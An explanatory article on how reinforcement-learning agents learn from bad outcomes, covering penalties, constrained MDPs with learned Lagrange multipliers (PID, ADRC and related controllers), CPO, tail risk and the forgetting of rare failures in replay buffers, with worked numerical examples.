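# How learned penalties and records of past errors shape the choices of reinforcement-learning agents

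## How a reinforcement-learning agent registers a bad outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores each result. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and large language models. Some results are bad, such as a robot falling over or a software agent deleting a file that its user needed. The ordinary learning rule responds to such an outcome only by slightly lowering an estimate of expected reward.

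Researchers have tried to extend basic reinforcement learning in two ways so that agents learn more from bad outcomes. Some subtract a penalty for harm and use experience to adjust its size or where it applies. Others keep records of earlier errors, as training data, running totals or written notes, and use them to inform later choices.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Anything in the past that affects the future must therefore be part of the state. The state includes a tally of earlier damage only if someone adds it. The policy is the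 rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy interprets it as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. Discounting reduces the weight of later losses as well as later rewards. At γ = 0.95, a loss of 10 that arrives fifty steps from now lowers the return by only about 0.77, so an agent can predict the loss accurately and still choose the action that causes it.

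The action-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q.

An agent that maximises expected return judges a risky action by its average return. For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between a corridor, which always returns 4, and a quicker ramp, which returns 5 unless the robot tips over, in which case it returns −10. If the robot tips over on a fraction p of its runs, the ramp returns 5 − 15p on average, which is better than the corridor as long as p is below one in fifteen. At one fall in twenty, the ramp averages 4.25, so the agent always takes it. If falls were ten times rarer but reduced the return by ten times as much (from 5 to −145), the average would still be 4.25 and the agent would make the same choice.

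Economists call this risk neutrality, meaning that the agent considers only the average outcome and ignores the spread around it. The owner of an expensive robot might well prefer the corridor. Murphy describes the objective as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, with summed reward in place of utility, and this substitution makes the agent indifferent to risk. A designer who wants a rare disaster to count for more than its effect on the average has to change the reward or the objective, for instance by averaging over only the worst fraction of outcomes.

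### One accident in the update

The agent does not know these averages. It has to estimate them from its own runs, and the simplest rule, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until a run is over and then moves the estimate part of the way towards the return that the run produced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [G − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the step size, a small number such as 0.1. Suppose Q for the ramp is 5 and the robot tips over. The bracket comes to −10 − 5 = −15, a tenth of that is −1.5, and Q falls to 3.5. If the next ten runs up the ramp each return 5, the gap between Q and 5 shrinks by a tenth each time, and Q rises to 5 − 1.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 4.48. The fall then makes up about 3.5 per cent of the weight in the estimate, and less than half a per cent after twenty more such runs.

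An ordinary Q-learning agent averages an error, such as a fall, into its Q-value and keeps no other record of it. A Q-value of 4.48 could come from one accident and ten clean deliveries or from a long string of slightly slow deliveries.

The recovery also depends on the robot returning to the ramp. After the fall, the ramp's estimate is 3.5 and the corridor's is 4, so a purely greedy agent would keep taking the corridor and never update the ramp's estimate. Learners usually avoid this by exploring. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the robot tries the ramp on about one visit in twenty. It needs four good runs to lift the estimate back above 4, so recovering from one fall takes roughly eighty visits to the junction, even though the ramp may well have been the better choice on average.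 With a step size of 0.01, the estimate would have dropped by only 0.15 and the robot would still have preferred the ramp, but it would also have been slow to react if the ramp had really become dangerous.

Many algorithms do not wait for the end of the run. Q-learning, the best known of them, updates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The agent's own estimate of what comes next stands in for the rest of the return. Murphy illustrates this with a row of three cells and a reward of 1 beyond the last. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, the cell nearest the reward reaches a value of 1 in the first episode, the next cell 0.9 in the second, and the farthest 0.81 in the third.

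Q-learning passes bad outcomes back to earlier states less readily than good ones, because its update uses the maximum action value in the next state, s′. If one action in s′ leads to a fall and another leads safely on, the update passes back only the value of the safe action, so the fall doesn't lower the values of the states before s′. Those values are correct for an agent that will always act greedily, but too high for one that still takes random actions near the edge. SARSA, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent will actually take next, so losses from its random actions do lower the values of earlier states.

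### Networks and replay buffers

A table with one Q-value per state-action pair is feasible only when there are few states and actions. For camera images or joint angles, researchers use function approximation, which replaces the table with a function, nowadays a neural network. They adjust the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the predicted value and the target in the update. In a table, the fall on the ramp changes only one entry, but in a network it changes weights that also affect the estimates for many other states, so the agent may avoid a similar ramp that it has never tried. Because the weights are shared, later training on quite different states can also overwrite what the agent learned from the fall.

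Neural networks learn better from varied batches than from one step at a time, so the deep Q-network (DQN), which became famous in 2015 for playing Atari video games, kept a replay buffer of past transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. In the basic algorithm, the agent acts for a number of steps and adds each transition to the buffer. The training procedure then draws random batches from the buffer and uses them to adjust the network's weights, so one transition can be used in many updates.

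The replay buffer is the first part of the agent that stores an accident as a separate record. Training samples the buffer at random, however, so a single fall among 10,000 stored transitions appears in only about one of every 310 batches of 32. If the buffer keeps only recent experience, the fall is eventually discarded. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) observed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that even a large negative reward then stops deterring a typical DQN.

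### Reward, cost and penalty

The robot's return of −10 combined the failed delivery with the robot's fall onto its side. Designers who care about safety often separate such outcomes, using reward to score progress on the task and a second signal, the cost, to score harm. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formal definition in which the MDP has a cost function as well as a reward function. A policy is allowed only if its expected total cost, discounted in the same way as reward, is at or below a threshold d, the budget.

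In principle, this second signal might be unnecessary. Murphy quotes the "reward hypothesis", which says that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, and adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals. If it is true, some single reward function already expresses the right balance between deliveries and falls, but that function is difficult to write down.

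A fixed penalty is a deduction for harm whose size the designer chooses in advance. Suppose the ramp's task reward is 5, the corridor's is 4, and the designer subtracts 100 for every fall. The agent then takes the ramp whenever it falls there on fewer than one run in a hundred. The penalty implicitly sets a tolerated accident rate, which changes with the task rewards. If congestion reduces the corridor's reward to 2, the agent tolerates up to three falls in a hundred for the same penalty. Raising the penalty can also make inaction the best policy. If the robot falls once in twenty runs even on its safest route, a deduction of 100 makes that route worth −1 on average, so the robot does best by staying on the charger. With a separate cost of 1 per fall and a budget of 0.01, the designer sets the accident rate directly, and training determines how to weigh falls against deliveries. The budget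 limits only the average number of falls, so the robot can still fall on any single run.

To deter an agent, a penalty must also change which policy is best. Murphy gives an example of how reward shaping, the practice of adding hints to the reward to speed up learning, can go wrong. A football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match. If the hint added at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, the policies that were best before provably remain best. Such a hint therefore cannot stop an agent from taking the ramp if the original reward favours it. It can only help the agent discover sooner that a harm is not worth it.

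Experience can determine how large a learned penalty is or which states receive it. In constrained methods, the penalty per unit of cost, called the multiplier, rises while the agent exceeds its cost budget and falls while the agent stays within it. Lipton and colleagues instead learned which states to penalise. They trained a second network, the danger predictor, to estimate how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a few steps, and subtracted its output, scaled by a factor they set by hand, from the Q-learning target. A fixed penalty given when the agent falls off the ramp affects earlier states only slowly, as Q-values spread backward. The danger predictor penalises the approach to the edge immediately, provided that it has seen enough falls to recognise the approach.

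### Chance and ignorance

Harm can come from chance that learning cannot remove (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the agent not yet knowing what an action does (epistemic uncertainty). *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty to random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy itself. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) attributes epistemic uncertainty to having observed too little data, so more observations reduce it.

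A plain Q-value does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose the robot has climbed the old ramp 1,000 times and fallen ten times, and has climbed a newly built ramp twice without falling. The average return is 4.85 on the old ramp and 5 on the new one, so a greedy agent picks the ramp about which it has almost no evidence. Murphy gives a Bayesian updating rule for actions that either succeed or fail. Starting from a uniform prior, the rule puts the expected rate of falls at about 1.1 per cent for the old ramp and 25 per cent for the new one, with a one in twenty chance that the new ramp's true rate is above 63 per cent. The 25 per cent depends heavily on the prior, and a builder who knows about ramps would start from one that expects fewer falls. But the wide range of possible rates is reasonable, because two runs give very little evidence of how often a robot falls.

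Uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance call for different remedies. The designer can address chance by changing how much weight bad outcomes get. The natural remedy for ignorance is to try the action more often, which is risky when the action may wreck the robot. It is less clear how well a trained network can tell the two kinds apart. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points to recent work that questions whether they separate cleanly in large models, where missing knowledge and random variation often interact. The distinction is still useful for choosing a method, but this work is a reason to be warier of any score meant to measure one kind alone.

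### Where a past error can sit

A past error can affect an agent's current action only if the system stores a record of it and later uses that record. The record can be in the network's weights, the replay buffer, the danger predictor, the multiplier, or a running total inside the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to each state and penalises every trajectory whose total exceeds the limit, so that the policy can act differently when little of the budget is left. An agent whose network takes its own history as input can respond to an error without changing its weights, and a language-model agent can write a note after a failed run and read it before the next.

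| Where the error sits | What is there | What reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | The error, averaged in with all other experience | The policy | At every action |
| Saved transitions (replay buffer) | The step itself: state, action, reward or cost, next state | The training procedure | Whenever a batch happens to include it |
| Danger predictor | An estimate of how likely a state is to lead to harm soon | The training procedure, which subtracts it from the reward | At each update |
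| Multiplier | The current price of one unit of cost | The training procedure, which sets cost against reward | At each policy update |
| Running total | The loss so far in this episode, or the budget left | The policy, as part of the state | At every action until the episode ends |
| Context or written note | The history of past steps, or a lesson in words | The network, with its weights unchanged | At every action while the text or history is in its input |

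## Penalties whose size is learned: constrained decision processes and the multiplier

As in the delivery robot example, a fixed penalty can be too low to deter harm or so high that the agent gets the most reward by doing nothing. The designer has to choose it before knowing how much reward the task offers for taking risks. A penalty that is too high also hampers learning, because the agent avoids actions that would have been safe and may never explore enough to master the task.

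Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how narrow the useful range of penalties is. They trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks, trying 25 fixed penalties on each task with ten random seeds per penalty, for a total of about a thousand training runs of ten million steps each. The budget was 25 units of cost per episode. The penalty that just met this budget differed from task to task, and return fell as the penalty rose above it. Task difficulty predicted this penalty poorly, since it grew over the three easier tasks and then dropped on the hardest. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the penalty keeps changing after deployment, even the smallest positive fixed penalty tried on one driving task reduced agents' return to at most three-quarters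 of its unpenalised level.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Constrained methods avoid this search by starting from a budget and letting training find the penalty. Their formal setting, an MDP with costs and budgets, is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. With a single cost, and writing J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is:

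maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Cost does not affect how policies rank until it exceeds the budget d. If two robots earn the same reward, one that never crashes ranks no higher than one that crashes as often as d allows.

Mathematicians have long handled constraints of this kind by moving them into the objective with a price attached. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0

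The price λ is the multiplier. The training procedure adjusts the policy to make L larger and adjusts λ to make it smaller. When cost is over budget, the bracket is positive and a higher λ reduces L. When cost is under budget, a lower λ does. Taking small steps in that direction gives the update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [J_C − d])

With a budget of 25, an average episode cost of 40 and a step size η of 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for harm.

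As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the net past overspending (all overspending minus all underspending). The multiplier holds no other record of earlier errors, so its value doesn't show where they happened or whether they were many small ones or one large one.

### PPO-Lagrangian

Information about where harm happens comes from a second network. PPO-Lagrangian, the usual baseline in this field, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the action leads to a higher return than the policy's average in the same state. To estimate advantages it trains a critic, a network that predicts return. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost critic, which predicts future cost in the same way, and combines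 the two advantages:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Suppose cutting a corner has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.08. At λ = 10 the numerator is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so training makes the robot cut the corner more often. At λ = 40 it is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so training makes the robot cut the corner less often. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the policy update roughly steady as λ grows. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) used this rescaling and kept the two critics separate, where earlier work had trained one critic on reward and penalty together. A single critic would have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changed, and λ can change quickly.

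Each round of training runs a batch of episodes, compares their average cost with the budget, adjusts λ, and then updates the policy and both critics. The adjustment can use more than measured cost. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a score from a model that compares the robot's camera view with a description of something to avoid, so λ can rise even when measured cost is within budget.

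Even when the penalty is learned, the designer still has to choose a starting value for λ and a step size. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the widely used code library OmniSafe, large values of either can leave the agent with little reward, and small values can leave it over budget.

### Two routes and a critical price

A robot can take one of two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 but ends in a crash on one trip in ten. The long route earns a reward of 6 and never ends in a crash. The robot is allowed at most 0.04 crashes per trip on average.

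If the robot takes the short route on a fraction q of its trips, it earns 6 + 4q on average and crashes 0.1q times per trip. The budget limits q to 0.4, so the best policy takes the short route at random on 40 per cent of trips and earns 7.6 on average. A CMDP may need a random policy like this one, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that needs no randomness.

With a penalty of λ for each crash, the short route is worth 10 − 0.1λ and the long one 6. Below λ = 40 the robot does best by always taking the short route, and above 40 by always taking the long one. At exactly 40 every mixture of the two scores the same, so no single λ gives the robot a reason to choose the best policy, the 40 per cent mixture, over all the others.

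Now let λ learn. It starts at 0 with η = 100, the robot switches fully to whichever route is better at the current price, and ties go to the long route. A round on the short route raises λ by 100 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 6, and a round on the long route lowers it by 4. After seven rounds on the short route λ reaches 42, and from then on it repeats a cycle:

| λ | Route taken | Crashes per trip minus budget | Next λ |
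|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Long | −0.04 | 38 |
| 38 | Short | +0.06 | 44 |
| 44 | Long | −0.04 | 40 |
| 40 | Long (tie) | −0.04 | 36 |
| 36 | Short | +0.06 | 42 |

Over the cycle, λ averages 40, the robot takes the short route in two rounds out of five, and its reward averages 7.6. Its average crash rate exactly matches the budget, but in each round it crashes either two and a half times as often as the budget allows or not at all.

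With a smaller step size, λ varies less, but the robot still alternates between the routes. At η = 10, λ ends up within 0.4 of the critical value, but only after the robot has spent 67 rounds on the short route. If each round consists of 1,000 trips, the robot crashes about 700 times while λ rises at η = 100 and 6,700 times at η = 10.

Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement-learning problems have zero duality gap, a result often cited in support of these methods. Spoor and colleagues take it to guarantee that the multiplier approach can in principle solve such problems exactly. Let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. A policy within budget loses nothing to the penalty term, so g(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the budget. The duality gap is the distance between that reward and the lowest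 point of g. For the two routes in the example, g(λ) is 10 − 0.06λ up to λ = 40 and 6 + 0.04λ after it. Its lowest point is 7.6, at λ = 40, which is also the best reward available within the budget, so the gap is zero.

This guarantees that the best multiplier gives the correct optimal value, 7.6, but not that a policy which is optimal at that multiplier satisfies the constraint. At λ = 40, always taking the short route violates the constraint, yet it scores 10 − 40 × 0.06 = 7.6 in the Lagrangian, the same as the correct mixture. Spoor and colleagues describe the problem with the multiplier fixed at its optimal value as equivalent to the constrained problem. That is too strong here, because only one of the many policies that solve the first problem also solves the second.

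The theorem also doesn't cover what happens during training. Proofs that the alternating updates converge usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. To earn the 7.6 in the example, an engineer would have to save the policies from the cycle and draw one at random for each trip. Normal practice is closer to keeping only the best single policy that meets the budget, which in the example is the long route and earns 6.

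### Oscillation from delay

The robot with two routes replaces its whole policy after every change in λ, but a neural network changes gradually, and this delay is another cause of oscillation. λ rises while cost is over budget, so it peaks just as cost comes down to the budget. The penalty is then too strong, and cost keeps falling while the agent gives up reward it could have had. λ then falls until cost has climbed back to the budget, and by then λ is too low to prevent the next violation.

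Stooke and colleagues recognised the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. They ran their experiments in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Its robots move around an arena to reach goals or press buttons, and they incur a cost when they touch a hazard. The robots range from a point-like body to a four-legged machine with twelve joints. In most of the environments, costs under the ordinary update either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly.

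In a gradual version of the two-route problem, the fraction q changes in proportion to what the robot gains from the short route at the current multiplier λ, so that dq/dt = 4 − 0.1λ. The multiplier follows dλ/dt = α(0.1q − 0.04), where α sets how fast it changes. Setting both rates to zero gives the correct answer, q = 0.4 and λ = 40, but a system that starts anywhere else circles this point forever. In the general equation that Stooke and colleagues take from earlier work by Platt and Barr, damping comes from curvature in the reward and cost. Here both are linear in q, so there is no damping.

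Their repair was to borrow a more complete controller from engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess of cost over budget, I is the running sum of past excesses, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, set to zero if cost has fallen. The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to the ordinary update. The proportional term makes λ respond to the current excess before the sum builds up. In the gradual two-route problem, it provides the missing damping, and q settles at 0.4. It can't help a robot that switches routes completely, because no value of λ then gives a stable mixture. The derivative term raises λ when cost is increasing quickly, even if cost is still under budget.

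In a demanding button-pressing task with the four-legged robot, proportional control damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested. A larger step size for the ordinary multiplier also reduced them, but λ then jumped between extremes and returns fell. Across four environments, adding the proportional term reduced total excess cost over a wide range of step sizes, with each setting averaged over four runs. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

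The same work also addressed the multiplier's dependence on the units of reward. If the two routes gave rewards of 100 and 60, the multiplier's critical value would be 400, and with η = 100 it would take 67 rounds to reach that value instead of seven. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost part of the policy update by the ratio of the reward and cost gradients. Learning then followed nearly the same course over a hundredfold range of reward scales.

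Later evidence is less favourable to PID. Spoor and colleagues compared it with the ordinary update in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite with similar tasks, using six seeds per method. They measured the share of time steps with cost over the limit of 25 after the agent first met the limit.

| Task | Ordinary update: best return | Ordinary update: time over limit | PID: best return | PID: time over limit |
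|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never met the limit | Never met the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

λ itself moved more smoothly under PID on these tasks, but this did not reliably mean fewer violations. The result is not a verdict on PID in general, though, because the test used only one set of gains: 0.0001 for both the proportional and integral terms and zero for the derivative. At those values an excess cost of 30 adds only 0.003 to the running part of λ at each update, so on the Goal task λ may simply have risen too slowly. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, although gains from different code may not be on the same scale. What the comparison does establish is that PID needs tuning for each task.

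Spoor and colleagues also found an advantage of learned multipliers unrelated to stability. On the Button and Push tasks, agents trained with the ordinary update earned more reward than agents trained throughout at the best fixed penalty. The learned multiplier started near zero, so the agents first learned the task and then learned to do it within budget. This may be a good trade-off when training in a simulator, but a physical robot would commit the early violations in the real world.

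### Moving targets and smoothed responses

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates λ with another controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). This changes the update in two ways. First, λ responds to the gap between cost and a moving target instead of the final budget d. The target starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. An untrained agent is usually far over budget, so using d from the start would make λ rise sharply. Second, an observer keeps a running estimate of everything other than λ that pushes cost up or down, such as noise or the agent's progress on the task. The update uses this estimate to offset those effects before they cause a violation.

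When expanded, the ADRC rule is a PID rule applied to the moving target, with an extra term for the target's acceleration and gains linked through the observer's speed. Zhang and colleagues prove that PID is a special case of ADRC and derive a minimum observer speed that keeps the system stable under assumptions about how sharply the disturbance can vary.

The reported cuts with ADRC reach up to 74 per cent in the rate of violations, 89 per cent in their size and 67 per cent in average cost. These figures match a single setting in a sensitivity test, in which PPO controlled a racing car and the violation rate fell from 79.25 per cent under PID to 20.43 per cent under ADRC. In the main comparison, which covers four learning algorithms on two tasks, ADRC reduced the violation rate by between 3 and 42 per cent relative to PID, and the agents still spent between 29 and 71 per cent of training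 over budget. ADRC is also still sensitive to tuning. In the racing-car test, raising one gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from about 20 to about 70 per cent, though this was still below PID's 79 per cent.

The improvement persists after training. On a simulated swimming robot, Zhang and colleagues found that trained PPO policies exceeded the budget 14 per cent of the time with ADRC and 28 per cent with PID, with almost the same reward. In the racing-car task, removing either the moving target or the observer's adaptive speed made results worse, though still better than PID.

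Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, abandon the running sum and calculate λ afresh from each batch of episodes. They start from an awkward property of the Lagrangian. If the policy stays fixed and its average cost is c, the best λ is zero whenever c is below d and the highest permitted value whenever c is above it. (This jump is in the multiplier. With the two routes, it was the policy that jumped.) Their method adds curvature to the multiplier's objective, which produces a gradual response:

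λ = β(c + m − d), kept between 0 and a cap

Here m is a second average of cost that gives more weight to episodes that score well after the penalty, and β sets the sensitivity. Since m depends on λ, the program finds λ by a short numerical search. If all episodes cost the same, then m = c, and the penalty begins once cost passes half the budget. With β = 0.1, a budget of 25 and every episode costing 25, λ is 2.5.

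Compared with PPO-Lagrangian over five runs, this reduced the share of training updates over budget on two simulated walking robots, from 38.7 to 6.7 per cent on Ant and from 41.7 to 13.0 per cent on Walker2d. Final reward on Ant was almost unchanged, at 3,200 against 3,206. λ moved more than eleven times as far per update on Ant as in PPO-Lagrangian, which suggests that the timing of the changes mattered more than their size.

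Yu and colleagues included PID in a second set of tests, in which the agent sees through a camera, but not in those on the walking robots. They report that only their method met the budget in all 18 camera settings. PID met it in nine and missed by at most 5 per cent in the others, so the two methods differed little in keeping to the budget. The difference in reward was more impressive in some settings. On the easiest version of one task, the new method earned 19.46 and PID 8.99.

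Without the running sum, a small violation that persists no longer pushes λ steadily upward. Yu and colleagues prove that the method can reach the exact constrained optimum if β has a particular value, but calculating that value requires the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know. For other values, they bound the violation and the lost reward. On Ant, final cost stayed within budget for every β they tried, but the right scale still depends on the problem. In the two-route example, c + m − d can't exceed 1.06 if a trip has at most one crash, so β = 0.1 would keep λ below 0.11, while the critical value is 40.

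Another option is to add curvature to the policy's objective. An augmented Lagrangian does this by subtracting an extra term proportional to (J_C − d)². In the two-route example with λ = 40, the 40 per cent mixture becomes the only best policy, because the extra term lowers the objective for every other mixture. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies this idea to policies that generate each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It reports that the resulting agents met the cost limit on all the tasks tested, while earlier methods that reuse old transitions often oscillated and kept returning to policies with high reward and high risk.

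### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier enforces a single limit on average cost. A designer may want a stricter constraint, such as keeping expected future cost within a limit from every state the agent visits. Each state then needs its own multiplier, since a step that is harmless in the middle of a room may be dangerous at the top of the stairs.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that replace the number λ with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. Training raises the multiplier where the predicted cost is too high. Because the network generalises, raising the multiplier at one staircase also raises it in places that look similar. This is useful if those places are dangerous too, but the policy then changes in all of them at once. According to the paper, this generalisation amplifies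 the oscillation that already occurs with a single multiplier.

It is unclear how often a multiplier that varies with both state and action is worth the extra detail. The theory in *EigenSafe* (2025) called for one, but the researchers used a single number and found that it grew large enough to enforce the constraint. That is one implementation of one method, and a single number may work less well where the danger is confined to a few places.

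### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves a constrained problem at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the last one. It looks for the policy that improves reward the most among those that stay close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. The prediction is usable because there is a bound on how much the returns of two nearby policies can differ. If the chosen step would exceed the cost limit, the algorithm projects it back and tries shorter steps until one stays within the limit.

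In the two-route example, a CPO agent that started on the long route would increase q a little at a time and stop at 0.4, reaching the right mixture without a run of crashes first. A PPO-Lagrangian agent that exceeds the budget keeps exceeding it until λ has grown.

CPO's guarantee is approximate because the algorithm works from sampled costs and a simplified model of how each step changes the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO in the original Safety Gym comparison, and that CPO's search for an acceptable step takes a lot of computing time. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering several kinds of robot, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO and its relatives tended to keep rewards close to those of unconstrained agents but to become less safe on robots with many joints. On robot arms, however, Lagrangian methods struggled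 to learn the task at all.

### Rare, large harms within an average budget

The main objection to CPO and to every version of the multiplier is that a limit on expected cost, which is risk-neutral like expected return, permits rare, large harms as long as the average stays low. If a dent has a cost of 1 and an injury to a person has a cost of 100, one dent in 25 trips and one injury in 2,500 trips both average 0.04 per trip, so the constraint does not distinguish between them. Someone also has to decide that an injury should count as much as 100 dents, which often means asking people to label or compare harms.

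*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes keeping the remaining budget in the agent's state, measures how much variation an average can hide. The table gives the safety costs agents incurred while training on Car Goal, a Safety Gym task. The Lagrangian entry uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO.

| Method | Mean cost | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% of episodes cost at most |
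|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53.00 | 73.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |

PID had the lowest mean of the four but the worst extreme episodes. These results come from one task during training, so they don't establish that PID generally makes the tail worse, but they show that reducing the mean doesn't always reduce the tail. The multiplier's update uses only the mean, so it would not correct this problem.

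The right penalty for a rare harm is also hard to learn. Suppose the short route crashes once in 5,000 trips and the budget is one crash in 10,000. The critical value of λ is now 4 ÷ 0.0002, or 20,000. With 100 trips per update, about 49 updates in 50 contain no crash, and each of those lowers λ. At η = 100, λ rises by only 0.01 per update on average and would need two million updates to reach the critical value. At η = 1,000,000, it would need about 200, but each update without a crash lowers λ by 100 and a single crash raises it by 9,900, nearly half of the critical value.

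## Keeping failures in the training data: replay, forgetting and danger predictors

An agent's networks need examples of crashes to predict them, but once the agent learns not to crash, it stops producing those examples. Safe experience then fills the training data, the networks' estimates drift, and the agent may crash again. Engineers have tried to prevent this by changing which stored transitions are used for training, or by training a second network to recognise danger.

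### How an avoided failure leaves the data

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual setup for a DQN playing Atari games. The replay buffer keeps the last million transitions. Every four steps, the training procedure draws a random batch of 32, so it uses each transition eight times on average before newer data replaces it.

Suppose a robot with a full buffer falls 50 times in quick succession and then learns not to fall. The falls make up 0.005 per cent of the buffer, so about one batch in 625 contains a fall. Over the next million steps, about 400 of the 250,000 batches include one, and after that the buffer has no falls left.

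A bigger buffer only delays the problem. Even if the buffer kept everything, the same 50 falls would be 0.0005 per cent of the data after ten million steps. Lipton and colleagues argue that the states a policy avoids become a negligible share of the training data whether the network learns from fresh experience, a recent window or the whole history. Training on other parts of the ramp also changes the network's estimate at the edge. If rewards rise towards the edge, the network may extend that trend past the point where the robot falls.

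*Trial without Error* (2017) observed the drift directly in the video game Pong. A human overseer first blocked every action that the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The agent then played without the overseer and received a negative reward for each catastrophe. Its catastrophe rate settled at a low level but never reached zero. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. To check whether the policy's randomness alone was the cause, the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action. They concluded that the problem was forgetting.

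A network can forget even when the task stays the same. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that learning in one part of a game can damage what the network has learned about another, and that this is more common than researchers had thought.

More recent algorithms forget too. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to park a car perpendicularly for 500,000 steps and then switched them to diagonal parking. PPO and Drama, a newer algorithm that learns a model of its environment, lost much of the first skill soon after the switch. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer, kept the skill until the buffer was full and new data began to replace the old. The experiment tested a skill, not the memory of a danger, but new data replaces records of old failures in a full buffer in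 the same way.

Cost constraints do not prevent forgetting either. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), CPO and two multiplier methods incurred less cost than plain PPO but forgot more of earlier tasks. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. PPO with EWC forgot much less than CPO but did not account for safety. Safe EWC, a version that takes cost into account, also forgot less than CPO and had the lowest total cost. In one of the 2026 tests, Safe EWC again had the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting, but it earned less reward. The 2026 tests also included an agent that replayed old experience, but it ran out of computer memory on the larger problems.

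### Replaying surprising transitions

EWC protects the weights. Prioritised replay, the method that Schaul and colleagues introduced, instead changes how often training uses each stored transition. Q-learning already computes an error for every transition, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The method stores the size of this error with the transition and draws transition i with probability

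P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

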